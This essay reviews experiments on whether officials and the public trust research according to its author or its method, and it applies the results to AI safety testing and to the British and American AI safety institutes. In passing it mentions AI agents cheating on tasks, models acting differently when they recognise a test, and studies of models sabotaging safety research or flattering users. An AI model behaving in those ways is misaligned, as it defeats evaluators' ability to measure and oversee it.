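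Medicine has outcomes that nearly everyone accepts, such as death and heart attacks. AI benchmarks are more like surrogate markers, which may or may not predict real harm. Researchers can find out whether lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks by counting heart attacks. They can similarly check a benchmark against common AI failures, such as agents cheating on their tasks, but not against catastrophes that have never happened.

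Finally, an approved pill has the same ingredients as the one tested in the trial, but an AI developer can change a model's safeguards after the evaluator has tested them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. A model may also behave differently during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Drug trials have a similar problem, because patients who know what they are taking may report different symptoms, and researchers deal with it by blinding them. AI evaluators have no equally dependable method. An approval for an AI model would at least have to name the version and safeguards it covered, and lapse when the developer changed either in a way that could affect the result.

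## Do policymakers respond to the quality of evidence or to who presents it?

The FDA's staff reanalyse companies' trial data, but most officials work from summaries written by others. Several experiments have tested whether officials react more to the name on the research or to its methods. The name often has a large effect. The results on methods conflict. Brazilian officials gave more weight to larger studies, while American officials hardly distinguished a randomised experiment from a focus group.

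### Canadian analysts and switched authors

Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, asked policy analysts in Canadian provincial governments to read summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy. The research came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. For many of the analysts, he randomly changed the stated author but kept the text the same. The analysts rated each summary on a four-point scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible".

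In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein describes two results from British Columbia, where he began his research. One excerpt came from a report on the province's minimum wage by the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank. Analysts gave it the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage excerpts when it carried the institute's name. The odds of a higher rating were nearly four times as great when they thought University of Toronto academics had written it. The other excerpt was by University of Toronto economists, and analysts rated it very highly under their names. The odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when it carried the name of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-of-centre think tank.

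Suppose 40% of analysts would call the first excerpt at least somewhat credible under its real name, and 80% would say the same of the second. Switching the names would then raise the first figure to about 73% and lower the second to about 56%.

*The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), published in *Canadian Public Policy*, reports a replication in three more provinces. It confirmed that analysts found academic research much more credible than research from think tanks or advocacy groups, regardless of its content, and that they found sources with a more ideological image much less credible. In all, 701 analysts in four provinces took part.

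The analysts had some reason to be suspicious. If a think tank always reaches conclusions that suit its politics, readers learn little about the evidence from its latest report, just as they learn little from a "pass" given by an evaluator that passes everything. Doberstein thinks the analysts were prudent to consider the source but perhaps went too far. In UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), he says that many analysts were "giving academics a free pass", though academics also have biases and leave some null results unpublished. He did not vary the quality of the research, so his experiment can't show how much a better study would have helped the Fraser Institute.

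### Messengers in Spain and Peru

The same think tank can persuade some officials and not others. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in 5,678 Spanish municipalities. The experiment used a cheap and uncontroversial policy, improving the town's Wikipedia page, because an earlier randomised trial had found that this attracts tourists. Some local governments heard about the trial from a think tank that shared their politics, some from one with opposing politics, and some from a researcher at a foreign institution with no obvious politics. Others received a link to an article in a politically aligned or opposing newspaper, and a control group received nothing.

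The researchers then checked the towns' Wikipedia pages for the recommended changes. Information from a politically aligned think tank raised adoption by more than 65% compared with the control group (P = 0.03). Information from an opposing source had a small effect that chance could explain. The foreign researcher's effect was nearly half that of the aligned think tank, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from either that effect or zero.

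Once officials knew who had sent the information, politics did not affect whether they opened the full version, but it seems to have affected what they believed. In a separate survey of 1,600 local policymakers, García-Hombrados and colleagues presented research showing that a supposedly beneficial policy did harm. Participants changed their minds much more if the research came from an aligned or apparently neutral think tank than from an opposing one.

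Officials in Peru responded differently depending on who offered them evidence, before they had seen any of it. In *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, Hawkins, Wolferts and Nielson (2018) had American and Peruvian students contact more than 2,000 government officials, mostly by email, and offer to demonstrate a website in Spanish that summarised over 400 randomised trials of development programmes. Officials replied positively to 13.9% of the Americans' approaches and 6.4% of the Peruvians'. The Americans ended up meeting 7.2% of the officials they contacted, and the Peruvians 4.3%.

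The students' nationality had no bearing on the quality of the trials, since both groups offered the same website. But officials who agreed to a meeting did not necessarily believe what they heard there, and some may just have been curious about foreign visitors. The American team also had only six to eight students, and the Peruvian group was about the same size, so a few unusually persuasive or persistent students could have affected the gap. Hawkins and colleagues also tried telling officials that others in government had already shown interest, which made no detectable difference to positive replies or meetings.

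### American officials and the missing effect of method

In *What policymakers want*, a policy brief from Harvard's People Lab, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) tested how much officials care about the methods behind a result. In November 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 1,713 employees of American city and county governments. Participants imagined a city that wanted to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. On each of four screens, they compared two programmes described by 15 randomly varied details and said which, if either, they would recommend for a pilot or for implementation.

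| Change in the description | Change in the probability of recommending the programme (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable ones | +8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of a non-significant one | +4.2 |
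| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 (not statistically significant) |

The 2.2-point figure alone does not prove that officials ignored the method. A better method should make them more willing to recommend a programme that worked, but less willing to recommend one that did nothing or did harm. The figure is an average across all of these outcomes, so even officials who made perfect use of the method might show almost no overall effect.

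Spohn and colleagues have better evidence that officials are indifferent to method. A large effect counted for about as much with officials whichever method produced it, including a focus group, though it should have counted for more when it came from a randomised experiment. The wording of the result mattered more than the method. Describing a large effect as a percentage change, instead of in percentage points or standard deviations, raised recommendations by more than 10 points.

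Participants also rated the evidence as more internally valid when a programme had a large effect than when it had none, meaning that they had more confidence in the study's conclusion about the programme. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, although the researchers had assigned effects and methods independently. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. It would be especially harmful in safety testing, because an official might think better of a test that found no hazard, even though weak tests also tend to find none.

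These officials may not be typical. The researchers emailed 227,721 people and only 0.7% responded. Nearly three quarters of the respondents were Democrats or leaned Democratic. People who answer a survey about evidence are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the method might matter even less to the rest. Some participants may not have understood why one method was better than another. Those with more research experience or a better grasp of the terms seemed to give the method more weight, but almost all these differences lost statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

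None of the descriptions said who had carried out the study, so the experiment has nothing to say about the effect of a name.

### Evidence that officials do notice quality

Brazilian officials responded more to the quality of a study. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors. Each official estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They then learned the location and sample size of one randomised trial of such a programme, and could bid for its results with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the US. The average bid was worth about $36.

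The officials bid more for the results of larger trials, and moved their estimates further towards those results. Among participants who said they preferred large studies, 59% gave statistical precision as a reason. Whether the trial took place in the US or a developing country made no detectable difference. The officials still seemed to respond less to sample size than Bayes' rule would require, and about a quarter did not change their estimates.

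The contrast with the American experiment may come partly from what the researchers measured. Hjort and colleagues measured how far officials moved towards a study's result, whether it was higher or lower than they had expected, so good and bad news did not cancel out. The Brazilian officials also had only two facts about each study to consider, and something to lose by bidding on a poor one. The number of facts may not matter much, though, because in pilot surveys Spohn and colleagues found no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 details and tables with more than 20.

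Hjort and colleagues then tested whether research changes what governments do. They randomly invited some of 1,818 mayors to a session on trials showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised that probability by 10 percentage points. However, the speakers might have had the same effect by recommending the letters without mentioning any evidence. The mayors also heard about the research through a municipal association they trusted, working with researchers from well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues did not vary who presented the research, and say the credibility of different sources remains an open question.

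Officials can also accept a disappointing result and draw the wrong lesson from it. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) reports an email trial with 734,070 people in Illinois, which tested small financial incentives to open college savings accounts. The incentives did not work, though state officials who ran similar schemes had expected them to. Officials who saw the results became less keen to expand the incentives, but also less keen on experiments in general, even though this one had shown that the incentives were a waste of money.

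The officials may have disliked the bad news, or they may have doubted the study. Briscese and List (2026) planned a second experiment to find out, in which some officials would read about a different trial with a null result and others would also read why it was reliable. If doubts about the study explain the reaction, the extra information should reduce it. They planned to recruit at a conference in June 2026, but no results appear to have been published as of early December.

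The results may not settle how much officials care about method. Briscese and List aimed for between 100 and 300 responses across three groups. Even with 300, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it were at least 0.4 standard deviations. The description of the study's reliability also mentions its publication in the *Journal of Finance* alongside its randomised design and sample size, so if the description has an effect, the journal's name may be part of the reason.

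### Can the findings on source and method be combined?

The Canadian and American results together do not establish that officials judge research by its author and ignore its method, although the effect of authorship appears much larger. Attributing the Fraser Institute's report to university authors produced an odds ratio of nearly 4. If half of the American officials would recommend a programme backed by a focus group, the extra 2.2 percentage points for a randomised experiment amount to an odds ratio of about 1.1.

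The two figures measure different things. Doberstein asked whether research was credible, which can lead people to think about its author. Spohn and colleagues asked whether to recommend a programme, which also depends on cost and politics. An official can fully believe a study and reject the programme because the study found that it failed. The Canadian figure also comes from one striking example, while the American one is an average over thousands of comparisons.

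*Evaluating use of evidence in U.S. state governments* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing source and method together. In its conjoint experiment, civil servants from three American states chose between programmes supported by different kinds of evidence. They preferred evidence from independent government teams and university researchers. An "evidence-based" rating also made them more likely to choose programmes with more internally valid evidence. Source and method therefore both influenced the same group of officials, but the findings do not establish which had the larger effect.

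The rating may explain why method counted here but hardly registered with the local officials. With a rating, the civil servants did not have to judge the method's worth from a description. *Do you want government to support your policy idea?*, by some of the same researchers (Carter, Cheng and colleagues), reports that state decision-makers were 22% more likely to support a programme if it had both rigorous research and an "evidence-based" label. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the research from that of the label. It does fit the earlier prediction that a short grade for quality could compete with an evaluator's name, though officials would still have to trust whoever awarded the grade.

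The preference for universities over think tanks may not hold everywhere. The State of Minnesota's *Using Evidence to Inform Policy*, a report on American state officials, lists national think tanks, universities and independent state research teams among the sources officials favoured. Canadian analysts might have been more generous to a think tank without a strong political image.

### From local programmes to AI policy

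These experiments all concerned ordinary public policy, such as wages, tourism, housing and education. Officials who decide on AI face a different kind of evidence. A study of an eviction programme estimates how much good the programme does, while a safety test may show only that nothing went wrong. That result means little to officials who don't know how good the test was.

Some AI officials are better equipped to do this than the local officials were. AI safety institutes employ people who run such tests themselves, and national governments can ask a developer for more information. If the tentative pattern among Americans with research experience is real, method should matter more to these specialists. They also deal repeatedly with a small number of evaluators, so they can learn whose work is reliable.

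The experiments provide less evidence about ministers and legislators, who usually have less technical knowledge. Only 2.5% of the American sample held elected office. García-Hombrados and colleagues cite survey experiments in which policymakers resisted evidence against their prior beliefs more than the public did, but Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this among Brazilian mayors. The Spanish results suggest that an AI evaluator with a political reputation would persuade one side more than the other, even on a technical question.

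How policymakers respond may depend largely on what specialists pass on to them. A government scientist might read forty pages about a test and tell a minister only that a respected institute found the risk to be low.

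## Whose safety tests does the public trust, and does the quality of the tests change that?

Most of the public will learn only who ran a safety test, if they hear about it at all. In surveys, Americans prefer independent experts to AI companies as safety testers, but many have no firm opinion. The tester's identity seems to matter less in experiments that make people weigh it against other factors. The experiment closest to AI testing is a study of election audits. People in that study cared most about whether the results were public, and they cared more about how many ballots the auditors checked than about who the auditors were.

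### Surveys that ask only about the evaluator

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with technology and national security, asked Americans who should test AI systems for safety before release. Respondents could evidently choose more than one tester, since the shares reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* add up to well over 100%. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers a June 2026 poll that asked 1,690 US adults whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe.

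Two other surveys asked broader questions. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) reports what share of Americans trust various groups to govern AI. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, a news report, describes a poll in which Anthropic asked the public whom they trusted to make decisions about AI.

| Survey | Question | Independent experts | US government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should run safety tests? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
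| Verasight | Who is trusted more to judge a model's safety? | Not an option | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
| Fathom | Who is trusted to govern AI? | 56% | 35% | 50% |
| Leodex | Who is trusted to make decisions about AI? | 43% | Not reported | 15% |

Independent experts rank first whenever polls include them as an option, and Brundage and colleagues cite such polling to support private auditing. But "independent experts" doesn't name an organisation, and respondents may have imagined well-funded testers with full access and no ties to the industry. A question that named METR and mentioned that Anthropic could edit its summary might have drawn much less support.

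The surveys are less consistent on whether government or companies rank higher. The government is ahead in two of them, but companies lead by 15 percentage points in Fathom's. Support for the government also depends on whether respondents can choose other testers. In a University of Maryland survey, which asked about a single proposal, 78% favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. In Gallup's survey, which offered a choice of testers, 48% chose the government. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how such AI develops. Companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

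### How firmly people hold these views

When asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more, 56% of people in the Verasight poll said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. If these people formed an opinion and about two thirds of them sided with Anthropic, the company would overtake the government.

The question was also about an ongoing dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, which Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes. Respondents may therefore have been choosing between these two parties rather than between governments and companies in general. Many probably knew little about either side's case. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

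*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found a similar lack of opinion in a survey of 2,000 US adults by the research organisation RAND. Respondents felt strongly that someone should monitor the most capable AI systems, with 48% rating this 10 out of 10 for importance. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, they most often answered "none of the above". Among those who did choose, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership.

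Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant it literally, because the list had no scientific body or non-profit on it. Running an AI system also differs from testing one, and someone might want a company to run the system and a government to test it.

People can support safety testing without having thought about it much. In the Verasight poll, 89% wanted companies to disclose their safety-test results, and 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The published answers on disclosure range from strong support to strong opposition and add up to 100%, with no "not sure" category. When three other questions let the same people say they weren't sure, 33% to 56% did. People are more confident about AI in general. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68% of adults called themselves very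 or somewhat knowledgeable about it, but this may be weak evidence that they could compare two evaluators.

### Experiments on AI companies and regulators

An experiment with 3,002 people, presented at a conference in 2026, used an information treatment and a conjoint design to test public reactions to AI audits. Firms gained from having audits, but people valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. Only an abstract appears to be publicly available, and it gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large the advantage of an external auditor was or whether a more thorough audit could have cancelled it. Brundage and colleagues say that research in several other industries also finds that audits make organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. That comparison also does not show how much more credibility a good audit adds than a poor one.

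Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to weigh who regulates AI against what the regulation is meant to achieve. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. Their preference for governments over firms was about a quarter as large.

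Countries also differed around that small average. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments, those in Brazil slightly preferred firms, and those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Across all countries, people had no clear preference about who should regulate AI in the workplace, but they wanted governments to regulate its use in policing and war.

The experiment was about regulators and did not mention tests, so its 12-point result is not an effect of rigour. But it suggests that a preference about who should be in charge can shrink when people have something else to consider. Gallup's respondents favoured independent experts over companies by 35 points when only the evaluator varied. The two figures measure different things, but hiring an outside tester will probably increase belief by less than 35 points.

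*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) comes closer to addressing the quality of the technology. In the study, 600 people in Singapore graded invented AI companies described by five features, each with three possible levels. Every participant graded 40 companies, and the analysis excludes the first 13 as practice. The table shows how much the main changes in these features raised the average grade.

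| Change in the description of the company | Change in grade |
|---|---|
| Explains fully how its technology works, instead of not at all | +1.82 |
| Envisions benefits for society and uses customers' feedback, instead of neither | +1.52 |
| Explains selectively how its technology works, instead of not at all | +0.87 |
| Follows international industry standards instead of its own | +0.62 |
| Follows national industry standards instead of its own | +0.47 |
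| Trains on a large public dataset instead of a small one | +0.43 |
| Technology copes with many complex environments, not just standard ones | +0.14 |

Openness had thirteen times the effect of performance. This may be partly because even the weakest company's technology worked in standard environments, and Prissé and colleagues think most participants expected to need nothing more. Participants also rewarded explanations they never saw and might not have understood. A company might earn much of this credit by publishing something long and technical.

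None of the descriptions said who had tested the technology. The closest feature was whose standards the company followed, where the main difference was between the company's own rules and anyone else's. Outside standards also seemed to make people value technical choices more. Training data that the company had designed for the task made no difference on average, but it raised the grade when the company followed international standards. A large dataset showed the same pattern more clearly. If that pattern is real, it resembles the Bayesian prediction that good methods count for more when someone trustworthy vouches for them. However, the design allows 40 such combinations of two features, and Prissé and colleagues report only some of the significant ones, so a few could be due to chance.

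Singapore may not be typical either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asia consistently trust their own governments to regulate AI more than people elsewhere do, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Outside standards might add less credibility where people distrust whoever sets them.

### Certificates, proofs and labels

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both a respected name and an extremely strong method. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. One group had a certified human adviser, and the other three had an AI called FinBot. The first FinBot group was told nothing about its quality. The second read that TÜV, a German body well known for inspecting cars, had certified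 that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes. The third read that FinBot had been mathematically verified. Formal verification is a proof that a system has some property, such as never recommending a risky portfolio to a cautious client, for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody tried.

| Adviser | Stated trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
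|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified by TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof increased stated trust in the AI. The differences in investment between the three AI groups were also well within what chance could produce (P = 0.54), so the median of €65,000 is weak evidence that verification is "decisive for investment behavior", a possibility raised in the paper's title. People tended to pick round numbers, so a few different choices near the middle of a group can move its median by thousands of euros. The money was imaginary, which may have made checking the adviser's credentials seem pointless.

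The investment outcome did change trust. Participants next read that over five years FinBot or the human had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year, partly because of market conditions. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain, so the average person who read of a gain trusted the adviser more than about 89% of those who read of a loss. If people judge AI models in the same way, a year without a public accident could raise a developer's credibility more than a much better test would, even though such a year is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

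The participants may not have known what formal verification was, since the study explained it only briefly. They felt they had a clearer idea of how the verified FinBot worked, but they did not trust it more. Tausch and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Wischnewski and others in which people rated a seal for mathematical proof as more important than seals for transparency or training data, but seeing such seals did not increase their trust. People can therefore sincerely say that a strong method matters and still not trust a system more because of one, which is another reason for caution about the 89% who want independent review.

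Other studies of labels have had different results. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, mention an experiment in which trust labels for AI did increase trust, and research on online shops has had mixed results. One proposed explanation is that a label increases trust in a system people have some doubts about but adds little once they trust it enough. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels modelled on the European Union's energy ratings. The interviewees' trust depended most on how usable the label was and how credible the body behind it was. They disagreed about whether companies could certify themselves. These labels covered accuracy and energy use, and people may be less willing to accept a company's word on safety.

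The wording of a label seems to matter less than whether someone vouches for it. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines and stories about driving aids that called the AI either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The word made no detectable difference to how people judged the stories, their general trust or their intention to use the technology. "Trustworthy" slightly raised ratings of its ease of use and benevolence. Neither version involved certification, and no group saw the AI described without either word, so the experiment does not show what effect a certificate would have.

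A label may change what people say about an AI system without changing how they use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Warnings about the flattery lowered moral trust in the system by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. An evaluator's warning about a model could also damage the developer's image without making users more careful.

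### What people want from an election audit

Election audits resemble AI safety tests in several ways. Officials announce a result that voters cannot check, someone examines a sample, and the public hears that the result was sound. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, a conference draft by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), tested which features of an audit make Americans believe the result. In a YouGov survey, 2,000 people each saw three pairs of invented counties and chose the county in each pair whose election result they had more confidence in.

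The audits varied in who ran them, how many ballots they covered, how many miscounted ballots they found and what happened to the results. The winner's party and the office also varied. Jaffe and colleagues based the ranges on real audits where they could. For example, American states commonly audit between 1% and 10% of ballots or districts. The table gives changes in the probability of choosing a county, in percentage points. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

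| Change in the description | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results posted publicly instead of withheld | +21.9 | +22.6 | +24.1 |
| Results given to the media instead of withheld | +17.7 | +17.3 | +19.4 |
| 10% of ballots audited instead of 1% | +15.0 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| 5% of ballots audited instead of 1% | +8.1 | +11.2 | +5.5 |
| Outside contractor instead of local officials | +3.4 | +11.9 | −4.9 |
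| State officials instead of local officials | (+2.1) | (+0.5) | (+2.2) |
| 100 miscounted ballots found instead of none | (+0.9) | +7.4 | (−3.8) |
| Republican winner instead of a Democrat | (−1.6) | +15.1 | −13.6 |

If the share of ballots stands for rigour, rigour matters more than identity here, with an effect of 15 points against 3.4. Jaffe and colleagues write that who conducts an audit and how officials announce its results both matter more than the errors it finds, but by their figures the announcement matters far more than the auditor. The contractor's effect is also less certain. When participants rated each county separately, publication and the share of ballots again raised confidence, but the paper does not list the contractor's effect among the findings that held up.

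The average of 3.4 points understates how much people cared about who the auditor was, because the parties disagreed. Republicans strongly preferred an outside contractor, while Democrats trusted one less than they trusted local officials. Jaffe and colleagues trace this to the aftermath of the 2020 presidential election, when Republican politicians in Arizona and Wisconsin hired outsiders to re-examine the vote and Democrats attacked the results as partisan. Two well-known cases may have been enough to give "outside contractor" a political meaning. "Independent evaluator" could take on one too if people came to associate AI evaluators with one party or one side of the debate over regulation.

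Even within each party, the number of ballots audited had a larger effect than the choice of auditor. Auditing ten times as many ballots made a difference of 18.4 points for Republicans and 12.2 for Democrats, while the gap between the most and least trusted auditors was 11.9 points for Republicans and 7.1 for Democrats. Participants in both parties were also much more confident in an election when their own candidate had won, although the audit was no better. This effect was about as large as that of the audit's size.

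### Openness and errors

Publication doesn't make an audit more likely to catch a mistake, so it is not part of rigour. In the Bayesian calculation it raises *r*, the chance that a bad result reaches the reader, so it is reasonable for people to give more trust when results are published. Most of the 21.9-point gain came from ending secrecy. Giving the results to the media added 17.7 points, and posting them for everyone added only about four more. Large AI companies already publish system cards, so they may already have most of this benefit. The experiment can't show how people would react to a public report with its best evidence redacted, which is closer to METR's assessment of Anthropic.

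The number of errors hardly mattered overall, but the range tested was narrow because real audits almost never find more than 100 miscounted votes, and Jaffe and colleagues did not want to mislead people about American elections by describing worse ones. In a separate question, a candidate had won by 1,000 votes and an audit then changed the count by 10, 100 or 500. Confidence was lower with each larger change, and it fell three times as much between 10 and 500 as between 10 and 100. People therefore tolerated small errors but noticed ones that were large compared with the margin of victory.

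Republicans were more confident in audits that found 100 errors than in audits that found none. This is one result among many and might not replicate, but it makes sense if suspicious people take a perfect score as a sign that nobody looked hard. The Dutch psychiatrists who found a negative drug trial more credible than a positive one may have reasoned similarly. An AI evaluator that reports some faults may persuade sceptics more than one that reports none.

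In another part of the survey, some participants read only that a Democrat had won a presidential race, while others also read that audits had not changed the outcome. Both groups were equally confident. Confidence rose slightly, on one question out of three, when the text added that one state had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in its count. The larger error raised confidence about as much as the smaller one, so people may have responded to seeing a specific figure, whatever its size. Calling an AI model "independently tested" might do as little to raise confidence unless the company adds what the tester did and found.

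### When a strong test looks weak

People prefer large audits, but an audit's size is only a rough guide to its rigour. Suppose a candidate has won 60% of a million votes. If the race had been a tie, a random sample of 400 ballots, or 0.04% of the total, would show at least 60% for that candidate less than once in 10,000 tries. A sample that does show 60% is therefore strong evidence that the right person won. In a race decided by 100 votes out of a million, even a random sample of 100,000 ballots would usually be too small to identify the winner.

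Risk-limiting audits check only as many ballots as the margin requires. Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021), in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, suspected that the small samples would put voters off. In their study of 105 people in the US, participants felt less confident once they knew how many ballots such an audit had checked, even though the method was sound.

AI evaluators can easily report days of access, numbers of test questions and pages of results, and the public would probably reward larger figures. But a short test that targets one dangerous ability well can be more informative than thousands of routine questions. Evaluators who want to be believed therefore have some reason to expand their tests instead of improving them.

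### What a decisive experiment would vary

None of the experiments with detailed results varies both who tests an AI model and how good the test is. An experiment could do so by presenting the same claim throughout, such as that a model poses little risk of helping with cyberattacks, and attributing the test to the developer, a commercial auditor the developer pays, a non-profit or a government institute. It could also vary the method, from a review of the company's own documents, to ten days with the model, to a long inquiry with deep internal access. AI testing specialists would need to rank these methods beforehand so that the researchers did not have to guess which was stronger.

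The experiment should vary the size of the test separately from its quality. For instance, some participants could read about a small test that had caught known faults in earlier models, and others about a large one that nobody had checked against known faults. The experiment should also vary what the evaluator found and whether it published everything, a summary the developer could edit, or nothing. Otherwise participants would guess these details, and probably guess more favourably for evaluators they liked.

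Half the participants could also read a sentence on what makes a safety test strong. A short note like this changed which drugs people chose. Here it would help distinguish people who don't care about methods from people who can't judge them. Since stated trust and behaviour can differ, the researchers should record a decision with something at stake, such as whether participants let the model spend a little of their own money. They should also report results by party, because opposite reactions can cancel out, as they did with the election contractors.

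Such an experiment would have to be large. If about half of participants accept the claim and each person judges only one version, detecting a 5-percentage-point effect of the evaluator with 80% power takes roughly 3,100 people. Detecting whether a better test raises acceptance 5 points more for a trusted evaluator than for a distrusted one takes about 12,500. Asking each person about several versions would reduce these numbers. Of the experiments described here, only Lundgren and Tallberg's had that many participants, and they were spread over seven countries.

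## How have government AI safety institutes been received?

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the nearest evidence is how people have reacted to real evaluators, starting with the British and American AI safety institutes. Most of the recorded praise and criticism of these institutes is about whom they answer to, what they are for and which country they belong to, and much less is about the quality of their tests. This evidence is limited because several things usually changed at once, and people who comment in public may not be typical of those who don't.

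### Powers and access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and says it has "priority access" to top models. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. AISI's own *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

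The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's newest name and its mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess the AI systems of "adversaries", and work to ensure that the US dominates international standards. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months. His predecessor was hired and fired within days.

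American testing is formally voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release if developers agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the administration had meanwhile blocked foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and that OpenAI limited a new model to customers the administration approved. A developer might therefore hesitate to refuse a voluntary test. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, objecting to the government's role rather than the quality of its testing.

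Outsiders would struggle to judge the American testing methods because they are secret, so nearly everyone has to go by who ran the test. The White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published it. The administration later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

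### New names for much the same work

Both bodies were originally called an "AI Safety Institute". The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had already stated that both safety and security were in scope. The institute also still works on other topics, and its *Updates on AISI's work* lists 2026 studies of whether AI models would sabotage safety research and why they flatter their users.

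The American name change came in June 2025 and was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in his announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop read the new name as a shift from safety towards rapid development, but judged that the body's main role had changed little.

The reactions were mostly favourable, for different reasons. CIO Dive quotes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, which welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing and asked for CAISI to have enough resources. MacKenzie's post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, includes a statement welcoming the survival of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. The new name could appeal to industry even though the institute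 kept the work that safety advocates valued. CIO Dive also mentions worries about NIST's capacity after proposed budget cuts and the loss of key staff. Losing experts could make evaluations less rigorous, because an evaluator with fewer of them is likely to miss more.

Renaming an institute is close to an ideal test of whether its identity affects its credibility, because the name changes while the work largely stays the same. Polls taken before and after could have measured the effect, although many respondents would probably not have recognised either name. The American body has since changed its name again, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the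 Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The international network of institutes has also dropped "AI Safety" from its name, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

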